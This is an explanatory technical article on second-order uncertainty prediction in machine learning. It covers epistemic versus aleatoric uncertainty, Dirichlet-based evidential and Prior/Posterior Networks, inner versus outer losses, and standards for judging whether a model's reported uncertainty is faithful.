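# Second-order uncertainty prediction: why training losses fail to elicit honest uncertainty, and how to measure it

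## Predicting probabilities, and being uncertain about them

Second-order uncertainty prediction is a family of machine-learning methods in which a model outputs a probability distribution over probability distributions. Given a photograph, an ordinary classifier might return 70% for "cat" and 30% for "dog". A second-order classifier returns a spread of such pairs, and its designers intend the width of the spread to show how firmly the training data support the 70%. A wide spread would then be a reason to pass the photograph to a person or to collect more labels. Researchers dispute whether the usual training methods produce a reliable width, and the answer depends on some basic facts about probabilities and how to score them.

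### Two forecasters, one number

Anna has tossed a coin 10,000 times and counted exactly 5,000 heads. Ben has never seen the coin. Both say the probability of heads on the next toss is 50%.

Anna is unsure about the next toss because the coin lands at random. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome and remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. Ben has it too, but he also has no idea whether the coin is fair, bent or two-headed. This extra uncertainty is epistemic. It concerns the true probabilities themselves, and more data or knowledge can reduce it. Anna has almost no epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two types together, describes the limiting case, in which someone who knew the outcome distribution exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty, even if several outcomes stayed possible.

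Epistemic uncertainty can also occur without randomness. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but a dictionary would resolve the uncertainty. They also quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal "two quite different states of knowledge".

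The difference matters in practice when a forecaster may decline to bet, wait, or pay for more data. Ten more tosses, for example, would teach Ben a good deal but Anna almost nothing. If they must both bet on the next toss right now, the difference doesn't matter. Bayesians often make this argument, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept it for forced decisions.

The boundary between the two kinds does depend on how one sets up the problem. A coin toss looks aleatoric, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the old point that someone with the full physical state of the coin could predict the landing better than chance, so the same uncertainty becomes epistemic. In classification, an extra measurement can pull apart two classes that overlapped before. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic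 Uncertainty*, go further and call the existing discussion incoherent, because researchers attach several different mathematical quantities to each word. I think that complaint is fair, or at least

 fair enough to call for a fixed setting: the same inputs, the same possible outcomes, and one true probability for each outcome, which the forecaster may or may not know.

### Distributions over probabilities

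A first-order distribution is an ordinary probability distribution over outcomes. With K possible outcomes, it is a list of K non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The set of all such lists is the probability simplex. For a coin, the simplex is the interval from 0 to 1, since the probability of heads determines the probability of tails. For three classes, it is a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one class, and the centre represents equal probabilities for all three.

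A second-order distribution Q spreads probability over the points of the simplex. Averaging over Q gives a single first-order distribution, the mean prediction. Ben might hold a uniform Q, on which every bias of the coin is equally plausible. Someone completely sure that the coin is fair would hold a point mass, with all the probability at ½. That person is certain about the probabilities but not about the outcome. Both distributions have a mean prediction of ½, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman use this pair to show that averaging removes the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

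The usual second-order distribution for a coin is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has two positive parameters, and its density at a heads probability θ is proportional to θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1). The sum c = a + b is called the concentration. The mean is m = a/c and the variance is m(1 − m)/(c + 1), so for a fixed mean, the distribution narrows as c increases and approaches a point mass at m as c goes to infinity.

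The Dirichlet distribution extends this to K classes, with one positive parameter αₖ per class and a density proportional to the product of the terms θₖ^(αₖ − 1). The concentration c is again the sum of the parameters, class k has mean αₖ/c, and the same variance formula applies to each class. Dirichlet(2, 2, 2) and Dirichlet(20, 20, 20) both have a mean of one third for every class, but their standard deviations per class are about 0.18 and 0.06, respectively.

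These families suit learning from counts. Suppose Ben starts from the uniform distribution, which is Beta(1, 1), and then sees seven heads in ten tosses. By Bayes' rule, he multiplies his prior density by the probability of the data at each θ. The prior density is 1 everywhere, so the product is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³. This is the form of a Beta density with a − 1 = 7 and b − 1 = 3, so Ben's new distribution is Beta(8, 4). The general rule is to add each class's count to that class's parameter. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) derives this rule for the Dirichlet.

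| State of knowledge | Distribution | Concentration | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, no tosses | Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 0.500 | 0.289 |
| Ben, 7 heads in 10 | Beta(8, 4) | 12 | 0.667 | 0.131 |
| Anna, 5,000 heads in 10,000 | Beta(5001, 5001) | 10,002 | 0.500 | 0.005 |

In Anna's row, we assume that she too began from Beta(1, 1). If she watches the same ten tosses, her mean moves from 0.5000 to 0.5002. Her answer matched Ben's before the tosses but differs widely from it afterward, which we could have predicted only from their second-order distributions.

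Ben's uniform prior is a choice, however. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a uniform distribution does not represent pure ignorance, because it depends on the scale used. A uniform belief about the side length of a cube implies a non-uniform belief about its volume, although someone ignorant of one is ignorant of the other. The choice of prior hardly matters with Anna's 10,000 tosses, but with Ben's ten it makes his mean 0.667 rather than 0.7.

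Not everyone agrees on which belief is the most uncertain, either. Suppose Ben learns that the coin has either two heads or two tails, with even odds. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, uses a belief of this kind to show that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Ben's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the candidate probabilities, but it is almost zero if it depends on how many candidates remain, because only two are left.

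### Scoring a probability

Training or judging a forecaster requires a loss, a number that compares the forecast with what happened. Log loss is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the forecaster gave to the observed outcome y. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 70% heads has a loss of 0.357 if the coin lands heads and 1.204 if it lands tails. The Brier score uses squared error. For a coin, it is (p − y)², where p is the reported probability of heads and y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The same forecast then gives 0.09 for heads and 0.49 for tails. With more classes, the squared errors are summed over all of them, as in Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023). For a coin, that sum is twice (p − y)², and the factor of two doesn't change which report is best.

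Which report is best? Let θ be the true probability of heads. The coin lands heads with probability θ, at a cost of (1 − p)², and tails with probability 1 − θ, at a cost of p². The expected Brier score is therefore

θ(1 − p)² + (1 − θ)p² = p² − 2θp + θ = (p − θ)² + θ(1 − θ).

The forecaster controls only (p − θ)², which is zero at p = θ and positive everywhere else, so the true probability is the unique best report. If θ is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 or 0.5 gives 0.25. The remaining term, θ(1 − θ), comes from the coin's randomness, and no forecaster can avoid it.

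A loss is a proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports her true belief, and it is strictly proper if no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005; journal version 2007) set out the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. They treat scores as rewards to maximise, so their signs are the reverse of those for losses. They trace the Brier score to 1950 and log loss to 1952 or earlier, and both are strictly proper.

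A small change to a proper loss can make it improper. For example, replacing the squared error with the absolute error |p − y| rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes in 70% heads expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%. Gneiting and Raftery reject the corresponding reward, the linear score, for this reason. They also discuss the zero-one score, which only checks whether the outcome with the highest reported probability occurred. That score is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster with a 70% belief expects the same score whether she reports 51%, 70% or 99%, so she has no incentive to report her actual belief.

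Ben has a second-order distribution over θ rather than a single value in mind. Averaging p² − 2θp + θ over that distribution replaces θ with its mean m, so his expected score is (p − m)² + m(1 − m), which is lowest when he reports p = m. Before any new tosses m is ½, so his expected loss is 0.25, the same as Anna's. A proper scoring rule for first-order forecasts therefore gives Ben an incentive to report his mean honestly, but nothing else he believes about the coin affects his expected score.

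### Entropy, KL divergence and Jensen's inequality

The expected log loss splits in the same way as the expected Brier score. The unavoidable part is the entropy of the true distribution, −Σ θₖ log θₖ, which is 0.693 for a fair coin and 0.611 for a coin with 70% heads. The avoidable part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth to the report, Σ θₖ log(θₖ/pₖ), which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Reporting 90% for the 70% coin adds a divergence of 0.154, which brings the expected log loss to 0.765. Swapping the two, so that the truth is 90% and the report is 70%, changes the divergence to 0.116.

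Bickford Smith and colleagues treat such results as a way to construct measures of uncertainty. For a loss chosen to fit the decision, the lowest loss a forecaster can expect under her own beliefs measures her uncertainty. Squared error gives variance, and log loss gives entropy.

By Jensen's inequality, the value of a convex function (one whose graph curves upward) at the average of several inputs is never larger than the average of its values at those inputs. Log loss and the Brier score are both convex in the reported probability. Suppose a forecaster wavers between 50% and 90% heads, and heads comes up. Reporting the average, 70%, gives a log loss of 0.357, while picking one of the two candidates by a fair draw gives 0.399 on average, so she should report the average.

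### Second-order distributions from real models

Ben's update is a simple example of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian neural network does the same with its weights in place of the coin's bias. It starts from a prior distribution over weights and updates it on the training data to get a posterior. For a given photograph, each setting of the weights yields one point on the simplex, so the posterior over weights induces a distribution over those points. This is the second-order distribution for the photograph. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, observes that such a model can be epistemically confident that a task is aleatorically hard, which is Anna's position.

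For large networks, nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so practitioners approximate it by sampling. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random units switched off. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starts, and practitioners use the spread of their predictions on the simplex to approximate Q. Hoarau notes that some of these techniques can be interpreted as approximations of the Bayesian posterior, but that critics question what kind of uncertainty they capture. Ensemble members may agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

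Ensembles and dropout also require a lot of computation. For a small demonstration on measurements of iris flowers, Ulmer and colleagues trained an ensemble of 50 networks and drew 50 dropout predictions for each test point. At the scale of a modern image classifier, that means many training runs, or many passes through the network for every prediction. A single network that outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet in one pass is appealing because it avoids this computation.

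Ben could estimate a frequency because he saw ten tosses of the same coin. Such a network generally can't do this for a particular input because, as Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out, it gets at most one label for each. It has to pool the labels of similar inputs, on the assumption that their probabilities are also similar, so how much evidence it has about one photograph depends on which other photographs count as similar.

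## Networks that output a distribution over distributions

An ordinary classifier for K classes outputs K real numbers called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. To make the prediction second-order, designers usually keep the rest of the network and treat the K outputs as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution.

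*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) points out that a standard softmax network can be viewed as already predicting the mean of a Dirichlet. If αₖ = exp(zₖ), where zₖ is the logit for class k, and c is the sum of the αₖ, then the Dirichlet's mean for class k is αₖ/c, which is exactly the softmax probability. The Dirichlet's concentration is meaningless, though. Adding 2 to every logit multiplies every parameter by about 7.4, which narrows the Dirichlet a good deal but changes neither the mean nor the ordinary log loss. Something else in the training has to determine the concentration, and the designs differ mainly in what that is.

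### Evidential classification

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) replaces the softmax with a function that never returns a negative number, such as the ReLU, which keeps positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero. The paper calls the outputs evidence, e₁ to e_K, and sets αₖ = eₖ + 1. This is the same as Ben's update for the coin, with evidence in place of counts.

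Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, and the network outputs evidence (8, 1, 0) for one photograph. The prediction is Dirichlet(9, 2, 1), with a concentration of 12 and a mean of (0.75, 0.17, 0.08). The uncertainty score is the number of classes divided by the concentration, K/c = 3/12 = 0.25.

The score comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of Bayesian probability that lets a person assign belief to a set of outcomes without dividing it among them. The belief in class k is eₖ/c, so the photograph gets 0.67 for cat, 0.08 for dog and nothing for fox. The score is the remaining 0.25, the belief assigned to the three classes as a set. With no evidence, the Dirichlet is uniform and the score is 1. Evidence of (3, 3, 3) also gives 0.25, although the mean probability of each class is then one third, because the score depends on the total evidence and not on how it is divided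 among the classes.

The 8 is an output of the network, and training adjusts it to lower a loss. It isn't a count of anything, unlike Ben's seven heads.

### Outer and inner losses

Sensoy and colleagues considered several losses for this purpose, and the differences between them run through the whole field. The simplest applies ordinary log loss to the mean prediction. For an observed class y, the loss is

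log(c) − log(α_y).

If the photograph's label is "cat", this loss is log 12 − log 9 = 0.288, which equals −log 0.75. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, call minimising this loss "inner loss minimisation", because the averaging over Q happens inside the loss.

In outer loss minimisation, the averaging happens outside. One imagines drawing many first-order distributions from the Dirichlet, computing the log loss of each, and averaging the results. No sampling is necessary, because the average has a closed form:

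ψ(c) − ψ(α_y).

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. It behaves much like a logarithm, and the difference between its values at two positive whole numbers is a sum of reciprocals. With the label "cat", ψ(12) − ψ(9) = 1/9 + 1/10 + 1/11 = 0.302.

| Observed label | Its parameter | Inner log loss | Outer log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9 | 0.288 | 0.302 |
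| Dog | 2 | 1.792 | 2.020 |
| Fox | 1 | 2.485 | 3.020 |

The outer loss is larger in every row, as Jensen's inequality requires. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) approximates the gap between the two losses as (1 − p_y)/(2α_y), where p_y is the mean probability of the observed class. For "cat" that gives 0.014, which is close to the actual gap. The gap shrinks as α_y grows, so the outer loss, unlike the inner loss, favours large parameters.

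Sensoy and colleagues in fact chose the outer version of the Brier score. Averaging the squared error over a Dirichlet gives the squared error of the mean plus the variance of the Dirichlet:

Σₖ [(yₖ − pₖ)² + pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(c + 1)],

where yₖ is 1 for the observed class and 0 for the others. For the cat photograph, the error part is 0.097 and the variance part is 0.031. They prove that, for each class, the variance part is always smaller than the error part, and conclude that the loss puts fitting the label ahead of reducing the variance. But they picked it on experimental grounds. The two log losses had produced excessively high beliefs and less stable performance, and they left the theory of why to future work.

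They added a penalty for misleading evidence to this loss. They reset the parameter of the true class to 1 and compute the KL divergence from the resulting Dirichlet to the uniform Dirichlet. If the label is "cat", Dirichlet(9, 2, 1) becomes Dirichlet(1, 2, 1) and the penalty is 0.265, all of it due to the single unit of evidence for "dog". If the label is "dog", the eight units of evidence for "cat" remain and the penalty is 2.118. Evidence for the true class adds nothing to the penalty, however large it is. The weight on the penalty rises by 0.1 with each pass through the training data until it reaches 1, because a full penalty from the start could push the predictions for misclassified photographs to the uniform distribution before the network had learned anything about them.

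The training uses only labelled data. The network is meant to produce little evidence for inputs unlike its training data, but neither the loss nor the penalty is ever computed on such an input. To illustrate the intended behaviour, Sensoy and colleagues gradually rotate a handwritten 1. A standard network classifies it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, with high probability in both ranges. The evidential network's uncertainty score rises once the rotation passes about 50 degrees.

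### Prior Networks

Malinin and Gales started by deciding what shape the Dirichlet should have for different inputs. For a clear photograph of a cat, it should be narrow and near the cat corner of the simplex. For a familiar kind of photograph that could show either a cat or a dog, it should also be narrow, but between the two corners, like Anna's belief about her coin. For a photograph unlike anything in the training data, it should be flat, like Ben's belief.

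Their network, which they call a Prior Network, outputs αₖ = exp(zₖ), and they train it by minimising the KL divergence from a hand-set target Dirichlet to the predicted one. For a labelled training image, the target has nearly all of its mean on the label and a fixed concentration. They set this concentration to 1,000 for the digit-image data sets MNIST and SVHN, and to 100 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, they also added ordinary log loss to the objective.

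The flat target, with all parameters equal to 1, applies to out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind that the labelled training data don't contain. The method therefore requires such inputs during training. Nobody has samples from their true distribution, so Malinin and Gales used substitutes. For MNIST, they used a simple statistical model to generate artificial images near the edge of the training data. For SVHN, they used photographs from CIFAR-10, and for CIFAR-10, they used photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes.

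Unlike a Bayesian neural network, a Prior Network uses a single setting of its weights, which Malinin and Gales assume, for simplicity, is good enough. The width of the Dirichlet is therefore a learned output that reflects the examples of "known" and "unknown" its designers supplied.

No target covers the ambiguous photograph, because each training image has one label and its target always sits near a corner. A narrow distribution in the middle can only come from conflicting labels on similar images. In their 2019 paper, Malinin and Gales show that their original loss handles this case badly. They set the target's parameter to β + 1 for the labelled class and 1 for every other class, with β = 100, for example. If there are two classes and the labels split evenly between them, half of the targets are Beta(101, 1) and half are Beta(1, 101).

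The original loss is the forward divergence, from the target to the prediction. The average loss is minimized by the single Beta closest to a mixture with a peak at each end. A Beta can cover both peaks only by becoming U-shaped, so the best fit is roughly Beta(0.21, 0.21). Its concentration is 0.42, compared with 2 for the flat Beta(1, 1), so a familiar but ambiguous image appears to have more epistemic uncertainty than a completely strange one. Malinin and Gales observed this on artificial data with three overlapping classes, where their measure of epistemic uncertainty was higher on the boundaries between classes than outside the data.

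They fix this by swapping the two arguments of the divergence. The best prediction under the reverse divergence is the Beta whose parameters are the averages of the targets' parameters. In the example this is Beta(51, 51), which is narrow and centred on ½, as they wanted. The reverse loss also removed the need for the extra log loss. On CIFAR-10, without that extra loss, the error rate was 14.7% with the forward divergence and 7.5% with the reverse.

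The reverse divergence also connects Prior Networks to the evidential losses. With the targets above, Malinin and Gales show that the loss on a labelled image equals, up to a constant,

β × [ψ(c) − ψ(α_y)] − the entropy of the predicted Dirichlet.

The term in brackets is the outer log loss. Dividing everything by β = 100 leaves the outer log loss minus 0.01 times the entropy. Subtracting entropy penalises narrow distributions, so setting a target concentration by hand is equivalent to setting a penalty on narrowness by hand, at least for the labelled data. Any method with this setting raises the question of how far it determines the final spread.

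Malinin and Gales mainly measure uncertainty with mutual information, which is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the first-order distributions drawn from Q. Both terms have closed forms for a Dirichlet. The mean of Dirichlet(9, 2, 1) has an entropy of 0.721 and the average entropy is 0.648, so the mutual information is 0.073. The flat Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) has a mutual information of 0.265. In 2018 they also tried the differential entropy of the Dirichlet itself, which is highest when the distribution is flat. When they added strong noise to the MNIST images, mutual information no longer separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but differential entropy still separated them almost as well as before.

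### Posterior Networks

The need for out-of-distribution training data is a serious limitation, because the examples chosen may not resemble the unusual inputs the network later receives. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, avoid using such data by deriving the Dirichlet parameters from estimated densities. The network compresses each image into a short list of numbers (they tried lengths from 2 to 32), and a density estimated over those lists determines the pseudo-counts, which correspond to Sensoy's evidence. Where training examples lie close together, the density is high and the Dirichlet is narrow. An image that lands far from all of them should get a low density, few pseudo-counts and a wide Dirichlet, even though the network was never trained on out-of-distribution images.

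This method treats photographs as similar if the network maps them to nearby points, so its judgment of similarity is only as good as the mapping. If the network maps a strange photograph to a point near photographs of cats, the strange photograph gets the same pseudo-counts as a cat photograph would.

According to Jürgens and colleagues, the training loss is the outer log loss with an entropy penalty, so it has the same form as the reverse-divergence loss on labelled images. A low total pseudo-count indicates high epistemic uncertainty. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They found that *Posterior Network*, despite its density construction, was among the worst at detecting images far from the training data, as was Sensoy's method.

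In 2022, Charpentier and colleagues extended the design beyond classification with the Natural Posterior Network. It uses conjugate pairs, in which the second-order distribution stays in the same family after an update on data, as the Dirichlet does with class labels. For counts, such as the number of calls in an hour, the first-order distribution is a Poisson with an unknown rate, and the second-order distribution is a Gamma over that rate. The network outputs the Gamma's two parameters. Jürgens and colleagues list the same outer log loss, entropy penalty and pseudo-count score for this version as for the original.

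### Regression

When the outcome is a real number, such as tomorrow's temperature, the usual first-order prediction is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A second-order prediction is a distribution over pairs (μ, σ²). The standard choice is the normal-inverse-gamma distribution. Its parameters are γ, which can be any real number, and ν, α and β, which must be positive. Here α and β are single numbers, unrelated to the class parameters and the target setting above.

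One can draw from it in two steps. First draw σ² from an inverse-gamma distribution with shape α and scale β, which means that 1/σ² follows a Gamma distribution. Then draw μ from a normal distribution with mean γ and variance σ²/ν. The resulting density is proportional to

(1/σ²)^(α + 3/2) × exp(−[2β + ν(μ − γ)²]/(2σ²)).

Amini, Schwarting, Soleimany and Rus introduced deep evidential regression in 2020 with a network that has four outputs, one for each parameter. The output for γ can take any value. The others pass through a function that makes them positive, and α must exceed 1 so that the variances below are finite. The average noise variance is β/(α − 1), which measures aleatoric uncertainty. The variance of μ is

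β/((α − 1)ν),

and this is the usual score for epistemic uncertainty. It equals the noise variance divided by ν, so ν acts like a number of observations behind the estimate of the mean.

Suppose the network outputs γ = 3 degrees, ν = 2, α = 3 and β = 4. The expected noise variance is 4/2 = 2, and the variance of μ is 4/(2 × 2) = 1. The network therefore predicts 3 degrees, with a total variance of 2 + 1 = 3.

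Averaging over all the normal distributions gives the predictive distribution for the temperature. This is no longer a normal distribution, since it mixes narrow and wide ones. For a fixed σ², the temperature has mean γ and variance σ²(1 + 1/ν), the extra σ²/ν coming from the uncertainty about μ. Mixing over the inverse-gamma distribution then gives a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. It has

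- location γ,
- 2α degrees of freedom,
- squared scale β(1 + ν)/(αν).

The variance of a Student-t with d degrees of freedom is its squared scale times d/(d − 2). In the example, d is 6 and the squared scale is 4 × 3/(3 × 2) = 2, so the variance is 2 × 6/4 = 3, which agrees with the total above. Bengs and colleagues (2023) swap the scale and the degrees of freedom when they describe this distribution in words, but their formula for the loss is correct.

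The loss is the negative log density of the observed temperature under the Student-t. It applies log loss to the average of the first-order predictions, so it is an inner loss. If the temperature turns out to be 5 degrees, the loss in the example is 2.31. An outer log loss exists for the same four parameters, and Jürgens and colleagues give it as

½[log(2π) + log β − ψ(α) + (α/β)(y − γ)² + 1/ν],

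which comes to 2.90 here.

Amini and colleagues add a penalty equal to |y − γ| × (α + 2ν), multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses. The second-order distribution narrows as ν and α grow, so the penalty is large when the guess γ is far off and the evidence, α + 2ν, is high. At 5 degrees it is 2 × (3 + 4) = 14 before weighting. The penalty is zero when the guess is exactly right, however high the evidence. Like Sensoy's penalty, it needs only the labelled training data.

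### How the methods sort

Jürgens and colleagues classify sixteen published methods, ten as outer and six as inner. Nine of the ten outer methods are for classification, and five of the six inner ones are for regression. The task doesn't determine the choice, since both kinds of log loss have closed forms in both settings.

| Method | Network output | Loss | Penalty or hand-set target | Out-of-distribution training data | Epistemic uncertainty |
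|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensoy and colleagues | Dirichlet, evidence + 1 | Outer, Brier | KL to uniform, wrong-class evidence only | No | K/c |
| Malinin and Gales, 2018 | Dirichlet, exponential outputs | Outer, forward KL | Target concentration of 100 or 1,000 | Yes | Mutual information or differential entropy |
| Malinin and Gales, 2019 | Dirichlet, exponential outputs | Outer, reverse KL | Target with β = 100 | Yes | Mutual information |
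| *Posterior Network* | Dirichlet, counts from densities | Outer, log loss | Entropy | No | Pseudo-counts |
| Natural Posterior Network | Conjugate family for the task | Outer, log loss | Entropy | No | Pseudo-counts |
| Deep evidential regression | γ, ν, α, β | Inner, log loss | Error × (α + 2ν) | No | β/((α − 1)ν) |

An outer loss averages over the predicted distribution Q. The 2018 Prior Network's loss fits this definition only loosely, because its forward divergence averages over the hand-set target instead. The reverse divergence does average over Q, and the resulting loss explicitly contains the outer log loss.

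The scores in the last column are also on different scales. For the cat photograph, K/c is 0.25 and mutual information is 0.073, although both describe the same Dirichlet(9, 2, 1). The range of K/c also depends on the output function. Sensoy's parameters never fall below 1, so K/c cannot exceed 1. Exponential outputs can be arbitrarily close to zero, so K/c can be much larger, and for the U-shaped Beta(0.21, 0.21) it is almost 5. Each method therefore needs its own threshold for handing a photograph to a person, even where two methods rate the same photographs as the most uncertain.

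## What an honest uncertainty report would be

If a network outputs Dirichlet(9, 2, 1) for a photograph, the mean probability of "cat" is 75%, and we can use labels to check whether three quarters of such photographs contain cats. The data contain nothing to check the concentration of 12 against. Bengs and colleagues (2022) explain that estimating a second-order distribution in the ordinary way would require a sample of probability vectors from it. But the true probabilities for a given input are fixed, so no such sample can exist.

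Researchers want a report to be correct, meaning that it gives high probability to the true θ, and faithful, meaning that it expresses the learner's uncertainty appropriately. Faithfulness is harder to judge because there is nothing objective to compare it with, so anyone who calls a report dishonest has to choose a standard. Researchers have used several, which give different results even for a coin that landed heads in seven of ten tosses.

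### The forecaster's own belief

By the standard behind proper scoring rules, an honest forecaster reports what she believes. After seven heads in ten tosses, Ben's belief about the coin's probability of heads is Beta(8, 4), with a standard deviation of 0.131. This assumes that the tosses are independent, the coin has a fixed probability of heads, and Ben's actual prior was uniform.

Suppose Carla has handled many coins and starts from Beta(50, 50), which puts most of its probability close to ½. After the same ten tosses, her posterior is Beta(57, 53), with a mean of 0.518 and a standard deviation of 0.047. Her standard deviation is about a third of Ben's, and both reports are honest.

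If Ben states his prior, an outsider can check his arithmetic but not whether he should have held that prior. The number 0.131 has an empirical meaning in one case, when the coin comes from a factory that makes coins with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among all the factory's coins that show seven heads in ten flips, the true probabilities of heads have a mean of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.131. Carla's report would be right for a factory whose coins are nearly fair.

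Bengs and colleagues conclude from the missing sample that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian, and that the prior will always influence the resulting amount of uncertainty.

### Two conditions on the reporting rule

They also propose two conditions that don't fix any particular prior. Both concern the report that minimises a given loss on N observed labels, all drawn from the same true probabilities. They call the loss "appropriate" if both hold:

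- **A1.** Averaged over the possible data sets, the reported uncertainty never rises when N grows by one, and it falls at least somewhere.
- **A2.** As N goes to infinity, the report converges in probability to a point mass at the true θ.

The averaging in A1 matters because a surprise should make an honest forecaster less certain. After ten heads in ten tosses, Ben's belief is Beta(11, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.077. If the eleventh toss lands tails, his belief becomes Beta(11, 2) and the standard deviation rises to 0.096.

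A forecaster who always reports a point mass at the observed frequency satisfies A2, since the frequency approaches the truth. He violates A1, because his uncertainty starts at zero and stays there. Ben's rule satisfies both conditions if variance is the measure of uncertainty. A rule that counts every toss twice also satisfies both, and after seven heads in ten it gives Beta(15, 7), with a standard deviation of 0.097. So does a rule that counts every toss as half a toss, which gives Beta(4.5, 2.5), with a standard deviation of 0.169. Bengs and colleagues call the conditions minimal and use them to expose broken losses. The conditions can do that, but we can't use them to choose among these three reports.

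Outside the coin-tossing case, even an honest forecaster can violate them. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two coins. The first coin is fair, and all the training data are tosses of it. The second has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and the forecaster must predict how it will land. Her epistemic uncertainty about the second coin, measured by mutual information, is log 2 ≈ 0.693. No number of tosses of the first coin changes that, but a single toss of the second reduces it to zero.

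This counts against using A1 and A2 as general tests for networks, which often face inputs unlike their training data. It doesn't contradict Bengs and colleagues, whose labels all come from the coin in question. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data one can collect.

A small amount of relevant data may not reduce the uncertainty much either. Suppose the second coin lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time, and one training toss in 1,000 uses it. Young's bound then guarantees that, on average, at least a quarter of the initial epistemic uncertainty remains after 780 training tosses.

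### The spread across retrained models

Jürgens and colleagues take a frequentist approach. If you repeatedly drew fresh training sets of the same size from the same source, trained an ordinary first-order model on each, and recorded each model's prediction for a given input, you would get a distribution of predictions. They call this the reference distribution, and a second-order model should ideally report something close to it.

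For the coin, the first-order model that minimises log loss predicts the observed frequency of heads. If the true probability is 0.7, the reference distribution is therefore the distribution of the number of heads in ten tosses, divided by ten. It gives probability 0.27 to a prediction of 0.7 and 0.03 to a prediction of 1. Its mean is 0.7, and its standard deviation is

√(0.7 × 0.3/10) = 0.145.

This is close to Ben's 0.131, partly because Ben happened to see the number of heads one would expect from such a coin. The calculation uses the coin's true probability of heads, not his actual tosses. The standard deviation would be 0.158 for a fair coin and 0.095 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Researchers who use the reference distribution as a benchmark therefore work with simulated data, where they know the true probabilities.

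The reference distribution also depends on the training procedure. If the first-order model adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail before computing the frequency, its predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.121 when the true probability is 0.7. A model that always predicts ½ has a reference distribution with no spread.

Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that their standard depends on the model class, the loss and the optimiser. They call it a pragmatic choice that should not necessarily be read as a ground truth. It describes what one might expect from a second-order model whose design matches the first-order model's.

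### Epistemic calibration

A forecaster is calibrated in the ordinary sense if the events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Hoarau extends this to second-order reports for two classes. A model is epistemically calibrated if, for every distribution Q it outputs, the frequency of class 1 among the inputs that receive that Q equals the mean of Q.

Epistemic calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 photographs a mean probability of 70% for "cat", with a narrow Q for half of them and a wide Q for the other half. If 80% of the first half and 60% of the second half show cats, the mean is calibrated because the overall frequency is 70%, but the model isn't epistemically calibrated because the frequency within each half isn't 70%.

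Hoarau also gives an equivalent form that appears to test the spread. Let r be the frequency of class 1 among inputs that receive Q, and let m and v be the mean and variance of Q. If one draws first-order probabilities from Q, their average squared distance from r should equal v. But that average distance is

(r − m)² + v,

and it equals v exactly when r = m. The variance cancels, which leaves only a test of the mean. If two thirds of the coins that receive Beta(8, 4) land heads on the next toss, the report passes. Beta(800, 400), with a standard deviation of 0.014, would pass on the same coins, and so would a point mass at two thirds. I think the name promises more than the criterion delivers. The spread only helps to sort the inputs into groups.

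To estimate the calibration error, Hoarau groups test inputs for which an ensemble's members give similar lists of predictions. Within each group, he computes the average squared gap between the observed frequency and each member's mean prediction, then subtracts the average reported variance. He averages the absolute values of these differences across groups, weighted by group size. When the predictions within each group are very similar, the variance nearly cancels here too, so a mean that is off by 10 percentage points contributes only about 0.01.

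On artificial data with two overlapping classes, Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, did worst among the methods that produce a second-order distribution. Its error fell from 0.07 with 10 training points to 0.007 with more than 50.

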